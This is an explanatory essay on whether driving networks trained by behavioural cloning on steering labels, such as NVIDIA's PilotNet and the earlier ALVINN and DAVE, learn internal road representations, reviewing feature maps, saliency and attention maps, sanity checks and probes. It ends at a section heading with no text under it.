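# Whether behavioural cloning from a narrow action label, such as steering angle, produces internal representations of the task

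## What is behavioural cloning, and what counts as an internal representation?

Behavioural cloning trains a machine to act by copying recorded behaviour. For example, a person drives a car while a computer records the camera images and the person's steering. A learning algorithm then fits a function that predicts the steering from the images. This function is called a policy, which takes an observation and returns an action. The demonstrator, whose actions are recorded, can be a person or a program. The method is appealing for tasks like driving because almost any adult can show how to keep to a lane, even though hardly anyone could write down the rules that turn pixels into a steering angle.

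In 2016 a team at the chip maker NVIDIA used behavioural cloning on a real car, with camera images as input and human steering as the only label. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa et al., 2016) reported that the team's neural network had learned to detect the outline of the road, which nobody had marked in any image. If the network's steering depends on where the road lies, even on kinds of road absent from its training, then it has acquired something like perception from a single number per image. But a filter that responds to any sharp change of brightness would also respond to road outlines, which would be unremarkable. Distinguishing between these two interpretations requires some definitions.

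### Copying actions as supervised learning

Behavioural cloning treats learning to act as supervised learning, which is machine learning where every training example comes with the right answer. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) divides it into four steps: collecting demonstrations, choosing a form for the policy, choosing a loss, and adjusting the policy's parameters to make the loss small. A loss is a formula that measures how far the predicted actions are from the demonstrator's.

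Write the demonstrations as $N$ pairs $(o_i, a_i)$ of observation and action, and the policy as $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for all its adjustable parameters. If the action is a continuous quantity such as a steering angle, the task is regression, and a common loss is the mean squared error:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(a_i - \pi_\theta(o_i)\bigr)^2$$

Suppose the driver held a curve of 50 metres' radius, a steering value of 1/50 = 0.02 in the units NVIDIA used, and the network proposed 0.03. That frame adds 0.01² = 0.0001 to the sum. If the action is one item from a list, such as a chess move, the task is classification. The policy then outputs a probability for every option, and the loss is the negative log-likelihood, which is small when the policy gave a high probability to what the demonstrator actually did:

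$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid o_i)$$

Minimising $-\log \pi_\theta(a \mid o)$ is the same as minimising the squared error if the policy's output is the mean $\mu$ of a normal distribution over possible actions with fixed standard deviation $\sigma$. This loss then equals $(a-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2$ plus a constant.

Minimising squared error and predicting probabilities for separate actions can lead to different policies when more than one action is reasonable. Suppose a tree stands in the middle of a path, and half the demonstrations pass it on the left with a steering value of −0.05 and half on the right with +0.05. The single prediction with the lowest squared error is the average, zero, which steers straight into the tree. A policy that gives probabilities to separate options can put half on each side. Real data contain such cases. Net-Scale Technologies' *Autonomous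 Off-Road Vehicle Control Using End-to-End Learning* (2004), the final report on a model truck that learned to avoid obstacles, notes that its count of steering errors included cases where the network went round one side and the human driver the other, both correctly. The choice of loss therefore affects what a network has to encode about a scene, because minimising squared error requires it to predict only the average action.

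Cloning also differs from ordinary supervised learning once the policy is driving. Its outputs then affect what the camera records next, and small errors can lead it into situations that the training recording didn't cover. This mismatch is called covariate shift.

### Layers, activations and features

The policies are neural networks, which are built from nodes. A node multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a nonlinear function, one whose graph is not a straight line. The resulting number is the node's activation. Nodes are arranged in layers. The first layer takes the pixels as input, each later layer takes the activations of the layer before it, and the last layer outputs the steering command. Without the nonlinear functions, the whole stack of layers would be equivalent to a single linear layer. Training starts from random weights. The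 algorithm computes how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over the whole data set many times.

Image networks mostly use convolutional layers, in which a small grid of weights, called a kernel, slides across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position, using the same weights every time. The output is a feature map, a grid showing how strongly the kernel's pattern is present at each place. In an example from Net-Scale Technologies, a 3 × 3 kernel on a 14 × 14 image produces a 12 × 12 map, with 1,296 connections but only nine weights to learn. A kernel with positive weights in its left column and negative ones in its right column acts as a crude edge detector, giving a large activation where bright pixels on the left meet dark pixels on the right along a vertical line. Kernels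 in later layers take these maps as input and can respond to combinations of edges.

In this setting, a representation is just the pattern of activations, a list of numbers, that an image produces in some layer. People use the word "feature" both for something in the scene, such as the road's edge, and for the kernel or node in the network that responds to it. This is confusing because the relation between the two is what is in question.

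### One number per frame

Bojarski and colleagues wrote that their network had learned road features from a "very sparse training signal (steering alone)". The signal was $1/r$, where $r$ is the turning radius in metres. It was negative for left turns, positive for right turns, and zero on a straight road, where $r$ is infinite.

"Sparse" here means that each label contains little information. The truck's 2004 network took in 42,912 numbers at every moment (149 × 48 pixels from each of two cameras, with three colour values per pixel), but its label gave only the steering direction. A label with so few dimensions compared with the input is narrow. A snowy lane and a sunlit motorway get the same value if they bend by the same amount.

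Every frame has a label, though, so the signal is not sparse in time. The NVIDIA team sampled its video at ten frames per second, which yields 36,000 labels per hour of driving. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from a reward, a sparse reward is one that arrives rarely, such as a win or a loss after eighty moves. The program then has to work out which moves deserved the credit, and a loss does not indicate what the better move would have been. A cloned driver has neither difficulty, because each frame gives an error that shows which way the steering should change and by how much. The network therefore had plenty of feedback, all of it about one quantity, so if NVIDIA's claim is surprising, a lack of feedback cannot be the reason.

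### Three claims about a road edge

One can make three claims about a trained network and a feature of the road, such as its left edge. Each claim is stronger than the one before, and evidence for a weaker claim does not establish a stronger one.

The weakest claim is that the edge's position is decodable from a layer. To test this, researchers freeze the network, run a few thousand images through it, and record the layer's activations alongside the true position of the edge in each image. They then fit a probe, a small and usually linear model, to predict the position from the activations. If the probe predicts well on images left out of the fitting, the position is decodable. This shows less than it may seem to, because the edge was already in the pixels, and a layer near the input may still carry its position simply because earlier processing hasn't removed it.

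To show that the network uses the road edge, an experimenter has to intervene on it, either by shifting the edge in the image while leaving the sky and trees alone or by altering the activations that encode it. If the network does use the edge, the steering should change by roughly the amount that a road in the new position would require. A property can be perfectly decodable and still fail this test. For example, the colour of the sky might remain decodable through several layers because a kernel for asphalt also responds to it, without affecting the steering.

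The strongest claim is that the network uses the edge because the edge caused the demonstrator's action, and that its steering therefore still works in new conditions. If the driver steered by the painted centre line and every road in the recording was equally wide, the edge would predict the steering as well as the line does, and the network might learn to use the edge instead. Both weaker claims would then hold, because the edge's position could be decoded and changing it would change the steering. But on a road with a broad paved shoulder, the same network would steer the car off course because the edge is farther from the centre line the driver followed.

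This last claim combines an explanation of what guided the driver with a prediction about what will happen elsewhere. The explanation is hard to check because the recording contains the driver's actions but not the reasons for them. The prediction can be tested by driving somewhere else. It could fail even if the explanation is correct, since a network might rely on the same road edge that guided the driver and still miss it under snow if every edge in its training data ran between asphalt and grass.

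### From ALVINN to DAVE-2

Researchers were looking for representations of road edges inside driving networks long before 2016. In 1989, ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University along a 400-metre path through woods at half a metre per second. Dean Pomerleau's *ALVINN* describes a network that is tiny by present standards. Its 1,217 inputs came from a 30 × 32 camera image, a coarse laser range finder and one brightness unit. These fed 29 hidden units (nodes between input and output), which fed 45 output units for directions from sharp left to sharp right. The label was narrow despite the 45 outputs, because every target was the same hill-shaped pattern of values, centred on the correct curvature, and only its position varied.

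With a single hidden layer, one can display the weights into each hidden unit as a picture. When the training roads all had the same width, Pomerleau found that most hidden units became filters for one to three whole roads at different positions. When the widths varied, he found units of another kind, including one that responded only to the left edge of the road. This unit supported a wide range of steering directions, which makes sense because the left edge alone does not determine the middle of the road when widths vary. The network has to combine it with units for the right edge.

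Nobody had labelled an edge, so this looks like NVIDIA's result 27 years early. But nobody had driven, either. Pomerleau trained this version on 1,200 computer-generated road images, and the correct answer for each was the curvature that would bring the van to the road's centre seven metres ahead. Such a label is an exact function of where the road lies, cleaner than any human's steering. A 46th output unit also had as its target whether the road was lighter or darker than its surroundings, which is a label about the road and not about the action. (When Bojarski, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments*, write that ALVINN learned from a human driver's commands, that fits its later versions.)

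An early experiment by Pomerleau showed that a network can encode information that has little effect on its driving. The weights from the range finder looked sensible, since obstacles beside the expected road excited a hidden unit and obstacles on the road inhibited it. But when Pomerleau replaced the range finder's input with a constant, obstacle-free image and left the camera on, the driving did not get noticeably worse.

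Later versions did learn from a human driver, in under five minutes, and drove at up to 55 miles per hour. In his doctoral thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (1992), Pomerleau reports that networks for single-lane roads without markings mostly developed road-shaped filters, while networks for highways developed detectors for the painted lane markers. He acknowledged the limits of such interpretations, noting that his example of a left-edge detector also had large weights from the far right column of the image, which he could not explain.

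So he added a measurement called sensitivity analysis. He presented roads at systematically varied positions and angles, recorded how strongly a hidden unit responded to each, and multiplied the response by the unit's weight to the correct steering output. In one network with four hidden units, one unit responded to a wide range of roads but inhibited the correct direction in almost every case. It served to suppress wrong directions, which its response alone did not reveal. Because the method varies the road in the input and follows the effect towards the output, it gives some evidence that the network uses the unit's response to steer. It also showed that a network trained on a road with no left turns strongly inhibited the correct output whenever the road turned left, though the network's weights looked unremarkable.

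DAVE, a model truck from 2004, was named after the DARPA Autonomous Vehicle project, which the US Defense Department's research agency funded. Its network used convolutional layers in place of ALVINN's fully connected ones, and learned from about 225,000 frames recorded while a person steered by joystick through terrain with trees, rocks and walls. LeCun, Muller and colleagues later described the system in *Off-Road Obstacle Avoidance through End-to-End Learning*. The driver tried always to turn at about the same distance from an obstacle, and to go straight when none was in sight, so that most turns had a visible cause in the image. The network received images from a single moment at a time, because Net-Scale Technologies expected that two successive frames would reveal which way the driver was already turning.

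The evidence about DAVE's internal workings was thin. It consisted of snapshots of feature maps and a comment that they clearly showed successful learning. Bojarski and colleagues report that the truck averaged about 20 metres between crashes in complex environments. It tended to drive towards the sun when the sun was low. The network may have learned a bad cue, or it may have had little other visual information to use, because glare made the foreground very dark in the cheap cameras' images.

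Two of DAVE's engineers, Urs Muller and Beat Flepp, joined NVIDIA in 2015 and began a full-sized successor, DAVE-2, later renamed PilotNet. One question they considered open at the start was whether human steering paired with video contains enough information to learn to steer a car.

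## What did NVIDIA's driving network learn from steering angles alone?

DAVE-2 showed in about a year that the network could drive a car. It is harder to establish what the network learned in order to drive. The published evidence consists of feature maps for two images, released in 2016, and saliency maps and one experiment, released in 2017. The strength of this evidence depends partly on the training data, which contained more than the phrase "steering alone" suggests.

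### The label, the data and the network

Three cameras behind the windscreen filmed the road while a computer logged the driver's steering. Bojarski and colleagues converted each steering command to 1/r, where r is the turning radius, so that the label would not depend on the car. Two cars may need different wheel angles to follow a bend of the same radius.

The radius itself would have been a terrible training target. On a straight road a driver makes tiny corrections, perhaps a drift to the left with a radius of 10,000 metres and then the same to the right. The two are almost indistinguishable from the driver's seat, yet r jumps from −10,000 to +10,000, and a network that confused them would incur a squared error of 400 million. The inverse only moves from −0.0001 to +0.0001, passing smoothly through zero. (NVIDIA later gave up steering labels and trained the network to output a path instead.)

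By 28 March 2016 the team had recorded about 72 hours of driving, or 2.6 million frames at ten frames per second, before any selection. Most of it came from central New Jersey, with highway footage from four other states. The recordings included unpaved roads, tunnels, residential streets with parked cars, fog, snow and night driving. This variety affects what the network could learn, because few cues other than the road itself would predict the steering in all these conditions.

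The network received a colour image 66 pixels high and 200 wide. A fixed layer normalised the pixel values, followed by five convolutional layers and three fully connected layers, in which every node takes input from every node in the layer before. The fully connected layers had 100, 50 and 10 nodes and led to a single output, 1/r. Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) give the sizes of the convolutional layers in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning*. The last column below, derived from the kernels and steps, shows how much of the image can affect one activation.

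| Convolutional layer | Kernel | Step in pixels | Feature maps | Size of each map | Image patch behind one activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 5 | 2 | 24 | 31 × 98 | 5 × 5 |
| 2 | 5 × 5 | 2 | 36 | 14 × 47 | 13 × 13 |
| 3 | 5 × 5 | 2 | 48 | 5 × 22 | 29 × 29 |
| 4 | 3 × 3 | 1 | 64 | 3 × 20 | 45 × 45 |
| 5 | 3 × 3 | 1 | 64 | 1 × 18 | 61 × 61 |

The network had about 250,000 parameters, which was small even for 2016. Judging by the layer sizes, a little under half of them were in the fully connected layers. The team intended the convolutional layers to extract features and the fully connected layers to act as a steering controller. But training adjusted all the layers together, and the team acknowledged that it could not say where feature extraction ended and steering control began.

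### What people added to the steering signal

People tagged the footage with the type of road, the weather and what the driver was doing, but nobody marked road edges in the images. The team kept only the frames where the driver was staying in a lane. This removed lane changes and turns, where the right steering depends on where the driver wants to go, which isn't visible in the image. The team also gave curves a larger share of the training set than they had on the road, because otherwise a network that always output a value near zero would have had a low error on most frames.

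The larger addition was a set of images from positions no driver had steered through, meant to counter covariate shift. An attentive driver rarely comes near the edge of the lane, so the recordings contain few examples of getting back from there. The left and right cameras supplied views from two off-centre positions. The team made further shifts, and all the rotations, by warping the image from the nearest camera. It drew the sizes of these shifts and rotations at random from a normal distribution with twice the standard deviation it had measured in human drivers. For each shifted or rotated image, it computed a new steering label that would bring the car back to the desired position and direction in two seconds.

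Suppose a car travelling at 15 metres per second is half a metre too far to the right. To move half a metre sideways on a simple arc over the 30 metres it covers in two seconds, it needs a curvature of about 2 × 0.5 / 30² ≈ 0.001, a bend with a radius of 900 metres. The same stretch of straight road could therefore appear in the training set with three labels: roughly zero from the centre, −0.001 from half a metre to the right, and +0.001 from half a metre to the left.

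The warping treated everything below the horizon as flat ground and left everything above it in place. In images the team shifted this way, distant hills and clouds did not change, so they could not predict the correction. The position of the road could predict it, and so could the distortion of objects standing up from the ground, such as poles and trees. A later version of PilotNet came to rely on such distortions.

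The network therefore learned from steering alone only in the narrow sense that every label was a steering value. Many of those values were computed from the car's known displacement, which makes them close to labels for its position in the lane. The same is true of the computed curvatures used in ALVINN's early training.

An early failure shows how much the driving depended on these images. Before they had a car that a computer could steer, Bojarski and colleagues tested a small wheeled robot, the Husky, on a bicycle path, as they describe in their 2020 retrospective. Its network had learned from shifted images but not from rotated ones. The robot followed the path for a few tens of metres before wandering off. The team suspected that the network could correct a sideways displacement but not a wrong heading, so they added copies in which every pixel had moved left or right by the same amount,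 with matching steering corrections. After that, the robot stayed on the path.

### How well the car drove

The team tested each network in a simulator before putting it on the road. The simulator replayed recorded video and warped every frame to show what the camera would have seen if the network had been steering. Whenever the simulated car strayed more than a metre from the lane centre, which people had marked by hand for this purpose, the simulator counted an intervention and put the car back. The team assumed that a real intervention would take six seconds and defined autonomy as

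$$\text{autonomy} = \left(1 - \frac{\text{interventions} \times 6\ \text{s}}{\text{elapsed time in seconds}}\right) \times 100$$

Each intervention counts as six seconds, so ten interventions in 600 seconds give a score of 1 − 60/600, or 90%. At that score, a person takes the wheel once a minute on average.

On the road, Bojarski and colleagues measured the share of time the car steered itself, excluding lane changes and turns from one road into another. It was about 98% on a typical drive from their office in Holmdel to Atlantic Highlands, which would mean one takeover every five minutes if each lasted six seconds. The car also drove ten miles (16 kilometres) of the Garden State Parkway, a divided highway, without intervention. That run was probably better than average, since early versions averaged about 10 kilometres between interventions on that highway, according to the 2020 retrospective.

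These results are indirect evidence about representations. A network that steers a car for minutes at a time, on roads with and without painted lines, must have activations that vary with the position of the road, because otherwise its steering could not. The driving does not show what form this information takes, for example whether the network distinguishes a lane marking from a kerb or reacts to any long boundary that extends away from the car.

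### Feature maps for a road and a forest

Bojarski and colleagues showed the activations of the first two convolutional layers for two images as evidence that their convolutional neural network (CNN) had learned to detect road outlines. The feature maps clearly showed the road's outline in an image of an unpaved road, but contained mostly noise for an image of a forest with no road. The team concluded that this "demonstrates that the CNN learned to detect useful road features on its own".

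We would expect the activations for the road and the forest to differ in this way whether or not the network had learned anything about roads. An ordinary edge filter would also trace the road's sides, and it would turn the forest into clutter because leaves and branches have small edges everywhere. In an image 200 pixels wide, each first-layer activation depends on a patch of 5 × 5 pixels and each second-layer activation on a patch of 13 × 13. Neither patch is large enough to distinguish the edge of a road from the edge of a shadow.

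The paper lacks an obvious control, which is to run the same two images through the same network before training. A kernel with random weights still computes a weighted sum of neighbouring pixels, so its map keeps the general layout of the picture and may well show a road. The team also did not alter the activations to see whether the steering changed. The feature maps therefore show that the outline was visible in the early layers, as it was in the pixels, but not that the network used it.

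### How the 2017 saliency maps work

A year later the team looked for the parts of the image that mattered most to the steering, using a saliency map, which estimates which input pixels influenced the output. Bojarski, Choromanska and colleagues had already described the method in *VisualBackProp* (2016). They built it as a debugging tool fast enough to run in a moving car. Deep layers should have lost most of what is irrelevant to the steering, but their feature maps are coarse. Shallow layers have fine maps full of irrelevant detail. Multiplying the two should keep the detail only where the deep layers are active.

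The procedure, for one image, runs as follows:

1. In each convolutional layer, average all the feature maps into one. The last layer's 64 maps become a single strip of 1 × 18 values.
2. Enlarge the deepest average to the size of the layer below, here 3 × 20, by spreading each value evenly over the positions that fed into it and adding up where the spreads overlap.
3. Multiply the enlarged map, position by position, with the average map of that lower layer.
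4. Enlarge the product and multiply again, layer by layer, until the result has the size of the input image.
5. Rescale it to run from 0 to 1.

In a one-dimensional example, the deep layer's average might be (0, 3), with each value spread over three positions. The enlarged average is then (0, 3, 3, 3). If the layer below has the average (5, 0, 4, 1), the product is (0, 0, 12, 3). The lower layer's strongest response, the 5, becomes 0 because the deep layer was inactive there.

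In the published pictures, the maps highlight solid and dashed lane lines and the bases of cars. On a street without markings, they highlight the parked cars along its side, and elsewhere the grass at the road's edge. They leave out a nearly horizontal line from a pedestrian crossing. One map highlights a half-hidden construction vehicle of a kind the team believed was absent from the training data. In *Explaining How End-to-End Deep Learning Steers a Self-Driving Car*, a May 2017 post on its developer site, NVIDIA wrote that PilotNet "learns to recognize lane markings, road edges, and other vehicles".

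But the five steps use only the convolutional layers and leave out the three fully connected layers, which turn the last convolutional layer's activations into a steering angle. Replacing those three layers with random ones, or with a rule that always steers straight ahead, would not change the saliency map. The averaging in step 1 also gives all 64 maps equal weight, including any that the fully connected layers ignore.

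The mathematics in *VisualBackProp* has the same limit. For a simplified network without biases (constants that nodes add to their sums), it defines the contribution of an input pixel $X$ as

$$\phi(X) = v(X)\sum_{P}\prod_{e \in P} w_e$$

where $v(X)$ is the pixel's value, each $P$ is a path from the pixel through the network, and the $w_e$ are the weights along that path. The contribution is thus the pixel's value multiplied by everything that amplifies or shrinks it on the way, summed over all routes. After extending the definition to networks with biases, the paper argues that the saliency method approximates it well when kernels are small. All the paths end at the last convolutional layer, however, so this is a theory of what activates that layer and not of what turns the wheel.

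In *Towards Autonomous Driving of Personal Mobility with Small and Noisy Dataset*, Kobayashi and Enomoto (2021) used the method on an electric wheelchair that had learned from a driver's joystick. They objected that it is hard to say the method finds the region that contributes to the output, because it ignores the fully connected layers. They also found that a few extreme activations could dominate the map and blur it over the whole image. Their modified version rescaled every layer's activations and carried the calculation back through the largest 10% of the weights in the fully connected layers.

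The maps ignore the steering output, but this may do little harm in practice. Bojarski and colleagues compared them with maps from layer-wise relevance propagation, a slower method that starts from the network's output and distributes it backwards over the nodes that produced it. On driving images the two kinds of map looked very similar, even though only the slower method uses the steering output. The comparison was by eye, though, and it used two networks other than PilotNet, both trained on a public set of 190,000 driving images from the online school Udacity.

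Those two networks also provide the closest comparison to an untrained network. The team drew saliency maps for an example image after 0.1, 0.5, 1, 4, 16 and 32 epochs (passes through the training data), and the highlighting gradually settled on the lane markings. This is better evidence than the 2016 feature maps, because a fixed edge filter would not change with training. But even the earliest map came after about 19,000 images, so the series does not show what an untrained network would highlight.

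In one of the less flattering examples, the left-hand lane marking disappeared between two consecutive frames and the highlighting moved to the marking on the right. In another, the map highlighted other cars instead of the lane markings. On a sharp turn, the map highlighted a poor cue, and the predicted steering wheel angle was about 21 degrees off. The maps seem to track something about how well the network is performing, but they can't establish that the highlighted pixels determine the steering. As *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) notes, a map that resembles an edge detector's output can look coherent while being unrelated to a model's decision.

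### Moving the highlighted pixels

The main evidence is therefore an experiment in which Bojarski and colleagues altered the image and observed how the steering changed. They selected every pixel where the saliency map exceeded a threshold and extended the selected regions by 30 pixels. They then made three kinds of test image by moving only these regions sideways, only the rest of the image, or the whole image. For a range of shifts to the left and right, they plotted the median change in the predicted 1/r over 200 images.

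Moving the salient regions changed the steering in proportion to the shift, and by nearly as much as moving the whole image. Moving only the background had a much smaller effect. This experiment intervened on the input, which the 2016 work on feature maps did not, and the results are what one would expect if the network steered by the position of the salient regions. It is the best evidence in NVIDIA's early work that the network uses what it has encoded about the road.

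The network's response to a shift of the whole image was predictable from its training. Shifting all the pixels sideways roughly reproduces the view from a turned camera, and the augmented data paired such views with corrective steering. The experiment also shows which parts of the image produce this response, though the result would be more precise if the paper stated how much of the image the salient regions covered.

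The enlarged regions may have covered most of the image. The team chose 30 pixels by trial, to allow for the wide patches behind deep activations. This fits the table above, since a patch of 61 × 61 pixels reaches 30 pixels in each direction from its centre. But the input is only 66 pixels high. If the team worked at that resolution and extended the regions equally in all directions, a single highlighted pixel in the middle of the image would grow into a square covering 28% of it. Two upright lines, well inside the frame and more than 60 pixels apart, would cover 61%. Moving regions that large is not very different from moving the whole image, so area alone could explain some of the near-equality between the two results. The background may also have been largely plain asphalt, which looks much the same after being moved. Moving regions of equal area chosen at random, or by an ordinary edge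 filter, could separate these explanations, but the paper reports neither test.

The median also hides differences between images. It could have been small even if moving the background had strongly changed the steering in 80 of the 200 images. The team did not report separate results for lane markings, parked cars and grass verges, so the experiment doesn't measure how much each one mattered.

A network with a single kind of detector, for long boundaries that run away from the camera beside a smooth surface, could give the same highlights and respond to the same shifts. Each extended region contains a boundary and whatever lies on either side of it, and the experiment moved all of this as a block, so the result doesn't show that PilotNet had separate concepts of a lane and a car. The pictures fit this simpler account fairly well. The maps highlight the bases of cars, where they meet the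 road, and an unfamiliar construction vehicle has such a boundary too. The maps also omit the crossing line, which is evidence against a detector for edges of every orientation, but not against one for edges that run along the road. This account would still support much of the 2016 claim, because steering labels would have produced a detector suited to roads.

An episode from the winter of 2016–17 gives some reason to doubt that the detector would keep working elsewhere. NVIDIA prepared a car for public rides at the 2017 Consumer Electronics Show in Las Vegas, using training data recorded on the demonstration course in unusually rainy weather. When the sun came out, the car drove worse. As the show's opening approached, the fencing and banners around the course changed, and the car failed to stay in its lanes. Bojarski and colleagues quickly retrained the network on site with footage of different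 lighting and surroundings, and the car drove well throughout the event. The network may have been using the old fences as a guide, or the new ones may have triggered its road-edge detectors. Either way, its steering depended on objects beside the course that were irrelevant to the lane's position.

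## How can one test whether a cloned network encodes and uses a feature?

NVIDIA chose the regions for its 2017 shift test from a saliency map, but did not compare that map with one from an untrained network. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell whether a map reflects what the network learned or only its architecture. Probes have the same problem, because they can find information that training did not create. Changing the image or the activations gives stronger evidence that the network uses a feature, but the change may put the network into a state that no real road would produce.

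### Saliency maps from networks that learned nothing

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests. The model parameter randomisation test replaces learned weights with random ones and redraws the map. In its cascading version, the experimenter randomises the layers one by one, from the output layer towards the input, and redraws the map after each step. A map that depends on what the network learned should change drastically during this process. In the data randomisation test, the experimenter trains a second network on the same images with shuffled labels until it has memorised them, then compares its maps with those of the properly trained network.

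The tests covered image classifiers, including a large one trained on photographs. Maps of the plain gradient, which measures how much a slight change in each pixel would change the output, passed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back to the image, produced almost the same picture even after every layer had random weights. Methods that multiply the gradient by the pixel values gave mixed results. In their maps of a photograph of a bird, the bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had random weights, but the signs of the values were unrelated to those in the original map.

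Adebayo and colleagues traced this to edges, using a network with a single 3 × 3 kernel $w$. The network sets negative sums to zero and adds up the rest to get its output $l$. The gradient at pixel $x_{ij}$ is then

$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\,w_{km}$$

where $a$ is 1 at positions where the kernel's sum is zero or more, and 0 elsewhere. Take a kernel with 1s in its left column, 0s in the middle and −1s on the right. On smooth asphalt all nine values of $a$ are 1 and the gradient is 0. Beside a boundary, the right-hand column of $a$ may be 0, which makes the gradient 3. The boundary therefore shows up in the map although the network has learned nothing.

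This is a particular problem for driving because many of the longest and sharpest edges in a road scene are lane markings, kerbs and the undersides of parked cars, which people would also say matter for steering. A viewer who sees them highlighted will find the map convincing whether it came from a trained network or an edge detector.

Adebayo and colleagues did not test VisualBackProp, the method behind NVIDIA's maps. It would fail the first steps of the cascading test because it ignores the fully connected layers, but only running the test would show what happens when the lower layers are randomised. One could easily adapt the data randomisation test by shuffling the steering values among the frames, training the network until it has memorised them, and drawing the maps. If the road edges still stood out, the highlighting could not be evidence that the network had learned about roads from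 steering labels.

A method that fails a randomisation test isn't necessarily unsound. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome depends on the images. When each image contained a shape and a digit, and one network learned to predict the shape while another learned to predict the digit, guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object for each network and gave a visibly different map for a random network. A photograph with one prominent object has little else to highlight, so the maps for trained and random networks can look similar. A similar test for driving would train a second network on the same footage to predict something else, such as cloud cover, and check that the highlighting moves from the road to the sky.

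### Attention maps in steering networks

Some networks have a built-in attention mechanism, which multiplies the features from each part of the image by a weight. Unlike a saliency map, these weights are part of the computation that produces the steering. Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, added one to the five convolutional layers of NVIDIA's design. They trained the network to predict the inverse turning radius, using about 16 hours of driving from three data sets, mostly on highways in clear daytime weather.

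Adding attention did not make the predictions worse. On footage from the company Comma.ai, the average test error was 2.44 degrees of steering angle for the best attention network and 2.54 for a network without attention. Both fitted the training footage far better, with errors below half a degree. Kim and Canny also varied a penalty that encouraged the network to spread its attention. The three settings produced maps of different breadth but similar test errors, between 2.44 and 2.56 degrees. How much of the road a map highlights therefore depends partly on the designer's choice of penalty.

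They then checked which highlighted regions mattered. They scattered 500 points over the image in proportion to the attention, grouped them into blobs, blacked out one blob at a time and measured whether the steering prediction got worse. On the Comma.ai footage, 62% of the blobs were spurious, meaning that blacking them out had no appreciable effect on the accuracy of the steering, even though a viewer might have taken them for an explanation. On a data set from a Hyundai research centre, 58% were spurious.

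The filter can also discard regions that the network uses. Suppose the driver steered straight ahead, and masking a blob changed the network's output from 1 degree right to 1 degree left. The error would be the same size, so the blob would look irrelevant. The filter could also discard lane markings on both sides of the road, because the network may need at least one of them but steer well with either. A blob that has an effect when masked may not be a genuine cue, because the black polygon that covers it adds sharp edges to the asphalt, and these could change the output themselves.

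The maps are also less precise than they look. Kim and Canny's attention grid has 10 × 20 cells for an image of 80 × 160 pixels, or one cell per 8 × 8 pixels, but with NVIDIA's kernels and strides, the features in one cell can depend on 61 × 61 pixels, or 29% of the image.

Cultrera, Seidenari and colleagues, in *Explaining Autonomous Driving by Learning End-to-End Visual Attention*, tested an attention network in closed loop in the CARLA driving simulator. The network learned from about 14 hours of simulated driving with the steering angle as its only target, while the car kept a roughly constant speed of 10 kilometres per hour. It divided each image into 48 overlapping regions and had a separate attention layer for each of four commands, such as turning left at the next junction. It completed 84% of the benchmark's episodes, against 69% for a version without attention. The gap was widest,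 at 79% against 37%, for episodes with a turn in a new town in familiar weather.

These figures show that the design drives better, but they do not validate the maps. Cultrera and colleagues did not mask the highlighted regions or draw maps from an untrained network. Their smallest region covers an eighth of the image, too much to separate a kerb from the road beside it. The network also computes each region's weight from all 48 regions, so a region with a weight near zero can still affect the steering by changing the weights of the others. When they made each weight depend on its own region alone, success on a smaller set of single-turn episodes fell from 97% to 47%. They attribute the drop to the loss of information about where each region lies in the image.

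### Probes and their baselines

A probe asks for something more specific than a map does. For a layer with activations $h$, a linear probe predicts a property such as the car's distance from the lane centre as $\hat{p} = w \cdot h + b$, with fitted weights $w$ and a fitted constant $b$. Its score is usually

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (p-\hat{p})^2}{\sum (p-\bar{p})^2}$$

computed on frames left out of the fitting, where $\bar{p}$ is the average of the true values. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) traces linear probes to work by Alain and Bengio in 2016, who used them to follow how easily a classifier's categories could be separated from one layer to the next.

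Using a linear probe is a compromise. The next layer also begins by taking weighted sums, so the rest of the network can easily use whatever a linear probe can read. A low linear score does not prove that the information is missing, because a nonlinear probe, such as a small network with a hidden layer, may still find it. But a powerful enough probe could learn to find the lane from raw pixels, so a high nonlinear score may reflect what the probe learned more than what the network encodes.

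A control task, which Hewitt and Liang introduced for language models in 2019, measures how much a probe can memorise. In a driving version, the experimenter would assign a random number to each stretch of road, fit the same kind of probe to predict these numbers, and test it on other frames from the same stretches. Because the numbers are random, the probe can predict them only by recognising the place. If it does this well, the lane-position probe's good score may also come from recognising places.

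At ten frames per second, neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so a random split would put near-copies of the training frames into the test set. In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) held out entire drives when they fitted linear probes to features from a driving model. They also trained a classifier to identify the recorded scenario and lowered the overall score if the classifier did better than chance. However, their probes predicted speed, acceleration and the navigation command, which the driving model receives as inputs, so accurate predictions show only that the model preserved these quantities and are not evidence that it perceived anything.

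The most important baselines are the same probe applied to raw pixels and to an untrained network of the same shape. Lane position is hard to decode from a weighted sum of pixels, because weights that work for a pale line on dark asphalt give wrong estimates for a dark verge beside pale concrete. Random kernels followed by a nonlinearity respond to both kinds of boundary, so an untrained network may already make the position easier to decode. Adebayo and colleagues also note that randomly initialised networks have non-trivial representations, some good enough for classification.

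*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) applies linear probes to the activations of policies trained by behavioural cloning and by reinforcement learning. The probes predict surrounding vehicles 10 to 40 time steps ahead, and the paper reports how far they beat a probe on the raw input. With only 100 scenes of data, this advantage was only weakly related to how close the other vehicle would later come, so it was not much larger for vehicles that would come close than for others.

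### A worked example: distance from the lane centre

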